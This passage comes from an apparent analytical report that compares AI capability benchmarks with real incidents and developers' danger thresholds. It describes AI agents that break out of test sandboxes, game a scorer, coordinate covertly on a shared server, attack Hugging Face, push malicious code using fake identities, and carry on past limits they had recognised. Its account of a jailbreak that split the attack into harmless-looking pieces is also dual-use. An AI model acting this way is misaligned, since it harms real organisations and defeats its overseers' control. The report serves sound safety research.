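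The general index also sped up, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with those that don't. On the general index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, the reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check the results of hacking tasks, so the same training may be improving models' hacking ability.

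The jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is better evidence that hacking ability has moved ahead of other abilities, but AISI can't measure its size. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few humans have been timed on these six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its earlier estimate was fairly stable, since leaving out any one model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but it rests on one set of tasks.

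Epoch AI's separate cyber index does not rely on a single test suite. It estimates a lead of seven months for Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and a lead of about three months for GPT-5.5, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both leads are probably real, but either could be modest.

### A range that fell on first use

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

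The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Epoch index | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
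| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The general scores barely reflected this. Sol and Astra are five points apart on Epoch's index, and the 90% interval for Sol's score alone runs from 158.7 to 164.4. When Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described the two as performing similarly on the Artificial Analysis index. Soon afterwards, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead, at 53. A change in the index's mix of tests might explain the difference between the two reports. General impressions of GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. Zvi's *AI #197* called it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. On Zero Energy, it cut the median time by almost two thirds.

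Astra took over the same hardened network in all eleven runs. This shows that it reliably solves this problem, but gives much less evidence about how many other hardened networks it could take over.

Several other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI team responded to alarms. It was small and had no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual today. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

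Other features of the test may make it understate the risk. The agents had no internet access and no human help, and AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

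#### One test, five general scores

CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, allows a fairer comparison with general ability because several developers have used it. It tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. The results for Sol and Astra come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI collected the others from developers' reports.

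| Model | Epoch index | Success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 59% |

The general index ranks these five models correctly, which counts in its favour, although release order would have done nearly as well and five models are few. No one could tell from the index alone that the success rate is zero at a score of 153 and one in six at 158. Once someone has run the cyber test on a few models, the general score might be a reasonable guide to how the next one will do, provided its developer has not trained it specially for hacking. Mythos Preview is an awkward case because it scored 29.2%, slightly more than Sol, three months before Sol came out.

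### Uneven inside a single field

A list of dangerous abilities usually has one entry for hacking, but hacking consists of several skills, and models are better at some than at others. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a way of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits. It is uncertain whether it was also much better at finding weaknesses.

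Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses in software, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which of them matter. Among 21 notable organisations that Anthropic had given early access to Mythos Preview, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, so the firms were searching far harder than before, and the increase may not all be due to a better model. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

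Astra, whose cyber ability OpenAI classes as Critical, shows a similar split between two tests of exploits, with a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym has 898 flaws to ExploitBench's 41, and draws them from the Linux operating system and other programs as well as the JavaScript engine. Part of the gap arises because some of ExploitGym's flaws don't permit the required attack. Its builders estimate that only 60% to 70% do. If the true ceiling is 65%, Astra reached about two thirds of it.

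Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, gives a stranger picture.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well at the first three difficulty levels, and Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. Chance could explain some of this if each level has few tasks. Otherwise the labels, which presumably reflect how hard the tasks are for people, poorly predict how hard they are for models. An analyst who saw Sol fail 86% of the easy tasks might well have assumed that it could not do the hard ones.

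Biology has a similar gap between planning an experiment and doing it. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices did the laboratory work themselves, AI made no detectable difference to how many completed the central tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the two studies differ in other ways and AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help. But a single score for biology would combine both skills.

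### Replication, test awareness, business and research

An AI system replicates itself if it copies itself to another computer and keeps running there without human help. In AISI's tests, success rates on tasks that represent parts of this process rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The highest score on Epoch's general capability index also rose over roughly the same period, from 126 in 2023 to 150 in August 2025, so the index would have been a reasonable warning sign even though it includes no replication test.

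The abilities an AI agent needs to replicate itself did not improve evenly. When AISI published its replication benchmark, RepliBench, in April 2025, models could already rent computing power from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks more than half the time when it had ten tries. This standard is generous, since a model with a 7% chance on each try would have a better than even chance of at least one success in ten. Replication requires both of the abilities the models lacked, though a human accomplice could deal with an identity check in minutes.

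An agent's ability to recognise when it is being tested matters because some threats require it and because it can make test results less reliable. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so current ones may do better than the human baseline. An agent that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. This problem affects a hacking result like Astra's less, because a model can't fake a successful attack, though it can hide its ability to carry one out. Some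 testers also examine whether agents can get around human oversight.

The nearest thing to a direct test of long-term planning is a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and price over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, more than the $844 a person made in a single attempt, but its worst run ended with less than the initial $500. In such runs, models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and then failed to recover. On a later version, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000, compared with about $5,000 for Opus 4.5, which was released ten weeks earlier and scored five points lower on Epoch's index. The benchmark rewards patience and bookkeeping, but it doesn't test whether a plan would survive an opponent trying to wreck it, as a plan for seizing power would have to.

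AI agents show a clearer weakness in AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores about three points higher on Epoch's index, did much the same on one of the papers. The test covered only two papers, and researchers may be hard to please when judging work on their own question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. If the result holds more widely, these agents could already save researchers a lot of work, but people would still have to supply the judgement.

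### What separate passes say about joint performance

Most of these tests examine one ability, or several closely related ones. The next table lists what each requires and what the testers supplied.

| Test | What the agent had to do | What the testers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | use one hacking skill | a self-contained target |
| The Last Ones | plan and chain many hacking skills | access to the network, no defenders |
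| Zero Energy | the same, plus original security research | a start inside the network, no live defenders |
| RepliBench | one part of replication at a time | a simplified setting |
| Vending-Bench | plan, buy, price and keep records | a ready-made business |
| Kirgis and colleagues' cases | build and run experiments, write up results | the research question |

The cyber ranges come closest to testing a combination of abilities, because an agent has to plan and hack in the same run. But none of the tests requires an agent to combine hacking with persuading people, earning money and avoiding an active defender, which is roughly what a campaign without human partners would involve.

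Separate results can't fill this gap. Suppose a threat has four stages and an agent passes a test of each one 60% of the time. If its results on the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each, it completes all four 13% of the time. If it tends to succeed at all of them on the same occasions, the figure could be as high as 60%. If its failures fall on different occasions, it could be zero. For *k* stages with success rates p₁ to pₖ:

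max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ chance of completing every stage ≤ the smallest p

Retries change the result even more. With five independent tries at each stage, the agent passes each one 99% of the time and all four 96% of the time. The same test scores can therefore describe an attack that rarely works, if a failed attempt alerts someone, or one that almost always works, if it doesn't. AISI's ranges don't penalize failed attempts, so they test the case where failures alert no one.

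Separate tests also give the agent a clean start at each stage, whereas in a real campaign each stage begins with the results of the previous one, including its mistakes.

Researchers have begun to add opponents to these tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same AI attacker operates on the same network with and without AI defenders. The drop in its success rate measures how much the defenders hinder it. AISI also plans to add active defences to its ranges.

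Tests that combine hacking with persuasion or earning money are harder to run safely, because the agent would need real people or a very convincing imitation of them. AISI had been giving agents internet access in some cyber tests, to mirror the tools an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk tests after some of those agents acted against real people, an incident it reported in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing has resumed, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits make it harder to test several abilities together realistically, and to compare later scores with earlier ones.

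## Real incidents: which abilities AI agents used and which they lacked

Other AI agents had acted against real targets before the ones whose behaviour led AISI to pause its riskiest tests. Between November 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed four episodes in which AI agents attacked, or tried to attack, real people and organisations. In the earliest, spies deliberately used the agents. In the others, agents went beyond the hacking tests they were taking. Because the targets were not set up for a test, these episodes are better evidence than a simulated network of which abilities an attack needs and who or what supplies the ones the AI lacks.

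### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful.

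Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which included mapping networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved each move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further into it, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

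Those percentages don't measure how close the campaign came to running without people. Under the "and" rule, one decision that the AI can't make well closes a pathway, even if the decision takes only ten minutes. The operators made such decisions themselves, so it is unknown whether Claude could have made them. Claude's clearest weakness was accuracy. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

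The harness filled another gap by keeping track of the whole attack and giving Claude one piece at a time, which also hid the purpose of the work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and each piece looked harmless alone. The attack therefore depended partly on Claude being bad at recognising who was asking and why. As in the Golem Problem, a list of minimum abilities would miss this weakness.

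Anthropic is reporting on its own product and sees only what users do with it. The case is good evidence that an AI system can do most of the work in an espionage campaign. It doesn't show how much AI added to what the group could already do, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the organisations the group would have entered without it.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 without any human attacker taking part. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test built from 898 software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents at once. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*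 (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were clearly skilled enough at hacking. OpenAI's technical report describes how they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment, then found more flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

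The agents were much worse at judging what was worth doing. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some are impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking. But they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

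This mistake did not protect Hugging Face. Poor planning can keep an agent from achieving its aim without preventing harm, so a threat model has to specify whether it is about the agent's success or the harm. The official accounts differ on whether the agents achieved their aim. OpenAI writes that they completed their objectives, while METR found that by 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, so nobody knows how much further they would have got.

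#### What coordination added

The agents took on roles, assigned work and reserved shared equipment. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others passed their notes to successors as their runs ended, or stored copies on the board in case their machines were reset. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, but these newer agents had a shared folder that served as a workable substitute.

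Sharing discoveries also changes the arithmetic of the "and" rule. Suppose an attack needs two discoveries, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of making each one. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents makes both is about 0.5%. If the agents share what they find, the discoveries can come from different agents, and the chance rises to about 83%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the calculation treats the agents as independent, while copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. The attack followed this pattern. One agent found working credentials and then a first way into Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents joined in after a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and a third took the next decisive step that afternoon.

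METR thinks the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably couldn't have reached. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some of it was poor. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes step, heard nothing, and went ahead.

#### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

METR had access to the agents' written reasoning and found that they often noted that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents already on the board, over 90% quickly joined in anyway. One agent refused to take part, and none alerted a human. The agents could recognise the limit but had little propensity to keep to it. Early reports had given the impression that they didn't realise what they were doing. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion and thought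 the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Hugging Face did not have access to the agents' reasoning.

Propensity also explains part of what the agents didn't do. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first dropped it. The attack involved little persuasion, but this doesn't show that the agents were bad at it.

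### Tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which three models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that the test environment had no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

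These break-ins required little skill. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The targets were so poorly defended that older models might have broken in too.

The main difference between the three models was how they responded to evidence that a target was real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recorded that the system was real, and it carried on.
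- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model, the newest, broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

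Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that nobody set up as a comparison. The Mythos 5 run also shows how an agent can get past a weakness. It needed a phone number to open an account and failed several times to get money for one, but then found a way to register without paying.

AISI tested Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models from 25 to 28 July 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled the standard safety classifiers. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and Sol took the other two. These counts don't establish that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions, since the comparison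 depends on how many runs each model had.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. The Record notes that the agent's main strategy was social rather than technical, unlike in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

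A maintainer has good reason to distrust strangers and can read the code instead of relying on their arguments, which may explain why the agent failed to persuade this one even though AI outperformed champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One refusal is also weak evidence about how often such pressure would work. An attacker could approach hundreds of projects and might need only one to accept. It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

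### The abilities side by side

| Ability | Espionage campaign (2025) | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's most serious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber skill | enough, mostly with standard tools | strong, including unknown flaws | basic, and enough | not the main method |
| Planning | long stretches of work, but people and the harness held the overall plan | days of work based on a false assumption | persistent, but failed to obtain money | several steps towards one person's approval |
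| Persuasion | not needed (people deceived the AI) | barely used | not needed | tried and failed |
| Coordination | the harness divided the work among copies | strong and self-organised | none | none reported |
| Judgement about what was authorised | deceived by a cover story | limits often recognised, rarely respected | mistaken or ignored, except in the newest model | uncertain |
| Who or what filled the gaps | operators chose targets and checked results | other agents shared discoveries, and users had left credentials exposed online | a misconfiguration left the internet open | testers provided internet access, but nobody supplied the missing approval |

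The abilities that mattered differ from column to column, as one would expect if a harmful intrusion can happen in several ways. Cyber skill contributed to every successful break-in, but it ranged from trying weak passwords to discovering new flaws. How much skill an attack needs depends on its target, so anyone listing abilities with fixed thresholds would have to specify the kind of organisation being attacked.

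Coordination made up for the limits of single agents at Hugging Face, and human decisions made up for them in the espionage campaign, so a list of abilities has to cover the whole team, including any people. The tests provide little evidence about how an AI would do if it had to support itself, because in all three test episodes the developer or tester supplied the computing power and a hacking task. The only agent known to have tried to raise money failed.

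The row on judgement is another instance of the Golem Problem, because weak judgement helped cause the harm. Most of these agents would have been safer if they had better understood what was real and had been inclined to stop, but on a general score the better understanding would count as an increase in danger.

### Few cases, mostly self-reported

These episodes are a small selection. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. The best-known cases tend to have outside victims, so they probably make agents look more successful than they usually are. But some attacks may never be discovered. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that its models had broken in.

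The developers also control most of the evidence. OpenAI chose the period and approved the questions for METR's investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had only six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. METR warns that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

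In all three test episodes, the testers had switched off safeguards that normally come with the products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its standard product software and instructions cut the rate at which agents compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds, the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence about the risk from ordinary customers' use of the models than about the risk from developers' internal work, where such safeguards are often missing. Safeguards were in place during the espionage campaign, but the operators used persuasion to get past them for long enough to break into several organisations.

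Human error also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's models would not have reached real companies if someone had checked the network connection. The incidents are still relevant to AI risk, since people will keep making such mistakes. But the number of incidents partly depends on how carefully companies run their tests, so a rise from one year to the next wouldn't by itself show that models had become more dangerous.

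### Did general ability give the warning?

On one reading, these incidents show that generality was the wrong trigger, because serious events came before AI had broad human-level ability. The dates support this. The espionage campaign took place in 2025, the year Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 an AGI score of 57%. The attack on Hugging Face came about two months before Brockman suggested, in September 2026, that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI.

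The Hugging Face case also bears on Transformer's concession that loss of control depends on AGI. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so for more than a week it did not know what they had done. It could still shut them down once it found out, and losing track of a system is much less serious than being unable to stop it. Carlsmith's narrower conditions fit the episode better than AGI does, because the agents carried out long plans and sought more access as a means to other ends. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, and they labelled 66 as having a broad interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, though METR did not check these labels carefully.

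These four incidents are evidence against waiting for AGI before worrying about intrusions or about agents that exceed their instructions. None of them was a catastrophe, though, so someone could still prefer AGI as the trigger for concern about extreme harms, which may require broad ability even if smaller harms come earlier.

On the other reading, general scores did provide a warning, because the models involved were among the highest scorers of their time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 on Epoch's index, 11 points above GPT-5's score a year earlier. The index also ranked models in the same order as Irregular's test of complete cyberattacks did. An analyst who followed the index would have been watching the right companies and roughly the right models.

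This evidence is weaker than it looks. Developers run their most demanding hacking tests on their newest models, and well-resourced attackers presumably prefer the best tools they can get, so incidents would cluster among the top scorers even if the score had nothing to do with danger. To find out whether the score matters, someone would have to give weaker models the same opportunities and see whether they failed. In Anthropic's breaches, where basic techniques were enough, weaker models might well have succeeded.

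General scores also did not capture what was distinctive about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never released the model that did most of it, so that model had no public score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If its general ability was also comparable, a general score would not have distinguished it from Sol, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for persistence and collaboration. The model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, but this may overstate how much it differed from Sol, since OpenAI may have launched more copies of it. The four general measures compared above do not test how well copies of a model coordinate.

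More specific evidence gave better warning of the Hugging Face attack, and possibly of the espionage campaign. When Anthropic announced the campaign in November 2025, it cited tests that showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but these results may have come too late to give warning. At OpenAI, the clearest signs were in the agents' behaviour. In May 2026 its agents were leaving one another notes on a shared server and using it to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing this, and the staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline and added protections, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these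 signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

AISI had less information. Scientific American reports that the behaviour in AISI's tests was more severe than the institute had anticipated, even though OpenAI had published its disclosure only days before. Outsiders usually have even less information because they can't see a company's internal alerts. A public score may be all they have. That is a good reason to keep watching the score, but not to treat it as a measure of how an agent will behave.

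## Published thresholds: how developers and lawmakers define dangerous AI

The leading AI companies use their own tests and definitions to decide when a model needs special protection, though outsiders may have little more than a public score to go by. OpenAI first published its method in December 2023, and twelve companies have published such documents since a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company that writes down a threshold has to choose between naming particular abilities and naming a general level, so these documents are evidence of which approach companies use in practice.

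### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still applied in autumn 2026, sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to such harm and requires safeguards during development as well.

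Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also define danger separately for each field. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. One of its thresholds, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", concerns AI systems that sabotage work inside the company (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover cyber-offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

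| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | one field, with a person supplying the rest |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out whole attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | several abilities together, stated as one result |
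| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | one field, but a very broad one |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | contribute to chemical or biological weapons, at two levels | one field |
| Anthropic, sabotage | have high-stakes opportunities for sabotage | ability and, judging by the name, access |
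| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels for misuse | reach a level that brings "heightened risk of severe harm" in one field | one field |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | reason about how to pursue its own ends, to a degree that monitoring may not catch | two abilities together |

None of these thresholds is a general level such as AGI or a score on an index. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold comes closest, since a superhuman research scientist would have to be good at many things.

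Most of the thresholds specify a result but not the abilities needed to produce it. A model that can "execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" must be able to plan, find flaws, exploit them and recover from failures, but OpenAI doesn't list those abilities or set a level for each. Testers can check the result directly, as with the proxy tasks in a safety case, but a model may be one ability short of the threshold without anyone noticing.

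Several thresholds also list alternative pathways joined by "or". OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, completes the whole process without human intervention. The two pathways require different abilities from the AI because an expert supplies the rest in the first, while tools and equipment do so in the second.

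Small differences in a threshold's wording determine which models meet it. The 2021 baseline excludes earlier chatbots, because each new model would seem to add little if it were compared with its predecessor. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate parts of an attack. A model could make human hackers far more effective long before it automated their work, and it would stay below the threshold. This matters because in the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, people still made the decisions while the AI did most of the work.

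### One model at different levels

Each field has its own rating, so a model can be at different levels in different fields. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given to any model.

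The evidence combined tests and expert judgement. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench carried limited weight because OpenAI suspected that the training data might have contained some of the answers. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws in the same browser component. Astra beat Sol on it by a wide margin, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer when the user opened a web file, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

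The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes in detail only one browser and one operating system. Someone therefore had to judge how far the result generalises, which OpenAI's framework explicitly allows. Astra's later success on AISI's simulated Zero Energy network is evidence that it meets the other half of the threshold, which concerns complete attacks on hardened targets.

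Sol and Astra are only five points apart on Epoch's general index, but just one of them reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the threshold that matters most for the company's safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The specialist and the general-purpose model got the same rating because the threshold concerns only cybersecurity abilities.

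Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 but not the more demanding CB-2, a split within a single field. An aggregate score would hide both this split and Astra's.

Separate ratings let developers match safeguards to particular dangers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In tests that tried to talk the models out of their rules, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. The danger of those abilities would be little reason to restrict everyone's use of the model for mathematics.

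OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back larger training runs for longer, and then judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The threshold changed OpenAI's actions, but OpenAI itself decided when it had met the condition for continuing.

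### Abilities that fall just short

Field-by-field thresholds miss a model with several abilities that each fall below their own threshold but are dangerous together. OpenAI's framework only partly addresses this.

OpenAI does recognise some combinations of abilities. It warns that strong hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model get around the company's monitoring, making every other risk hard to track. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes deceiving people when the plan requires it, so it combines planning, persuasion and a dangerous skill.

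OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for long-range autonomy. It places autonomy among its "research categories", where it thinks the threat models or tests are not yet mature. A model's autonomy triggers a formal review of safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend) only if the model is already High or Critical in one of the three main fields. Under these rules, a model that hacks slightly less well than High requires, works unattended for days, and is very good at winning people's trust would cross no threshold.

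The definition of autonomous replication leaves a similar gap. It covers a model that survives, copies itself, acquires resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, but only if the model does this without using abilities from the main fields. Taken literally, this excludes a model that replicates with the help of moderate hacking skill. If its hacking is below High, the cybersecurity threshold doesn't cover it either. OpenAI's safety advisers could still catch this model, because the company bases its decisions on all the evidence, not only test scores.

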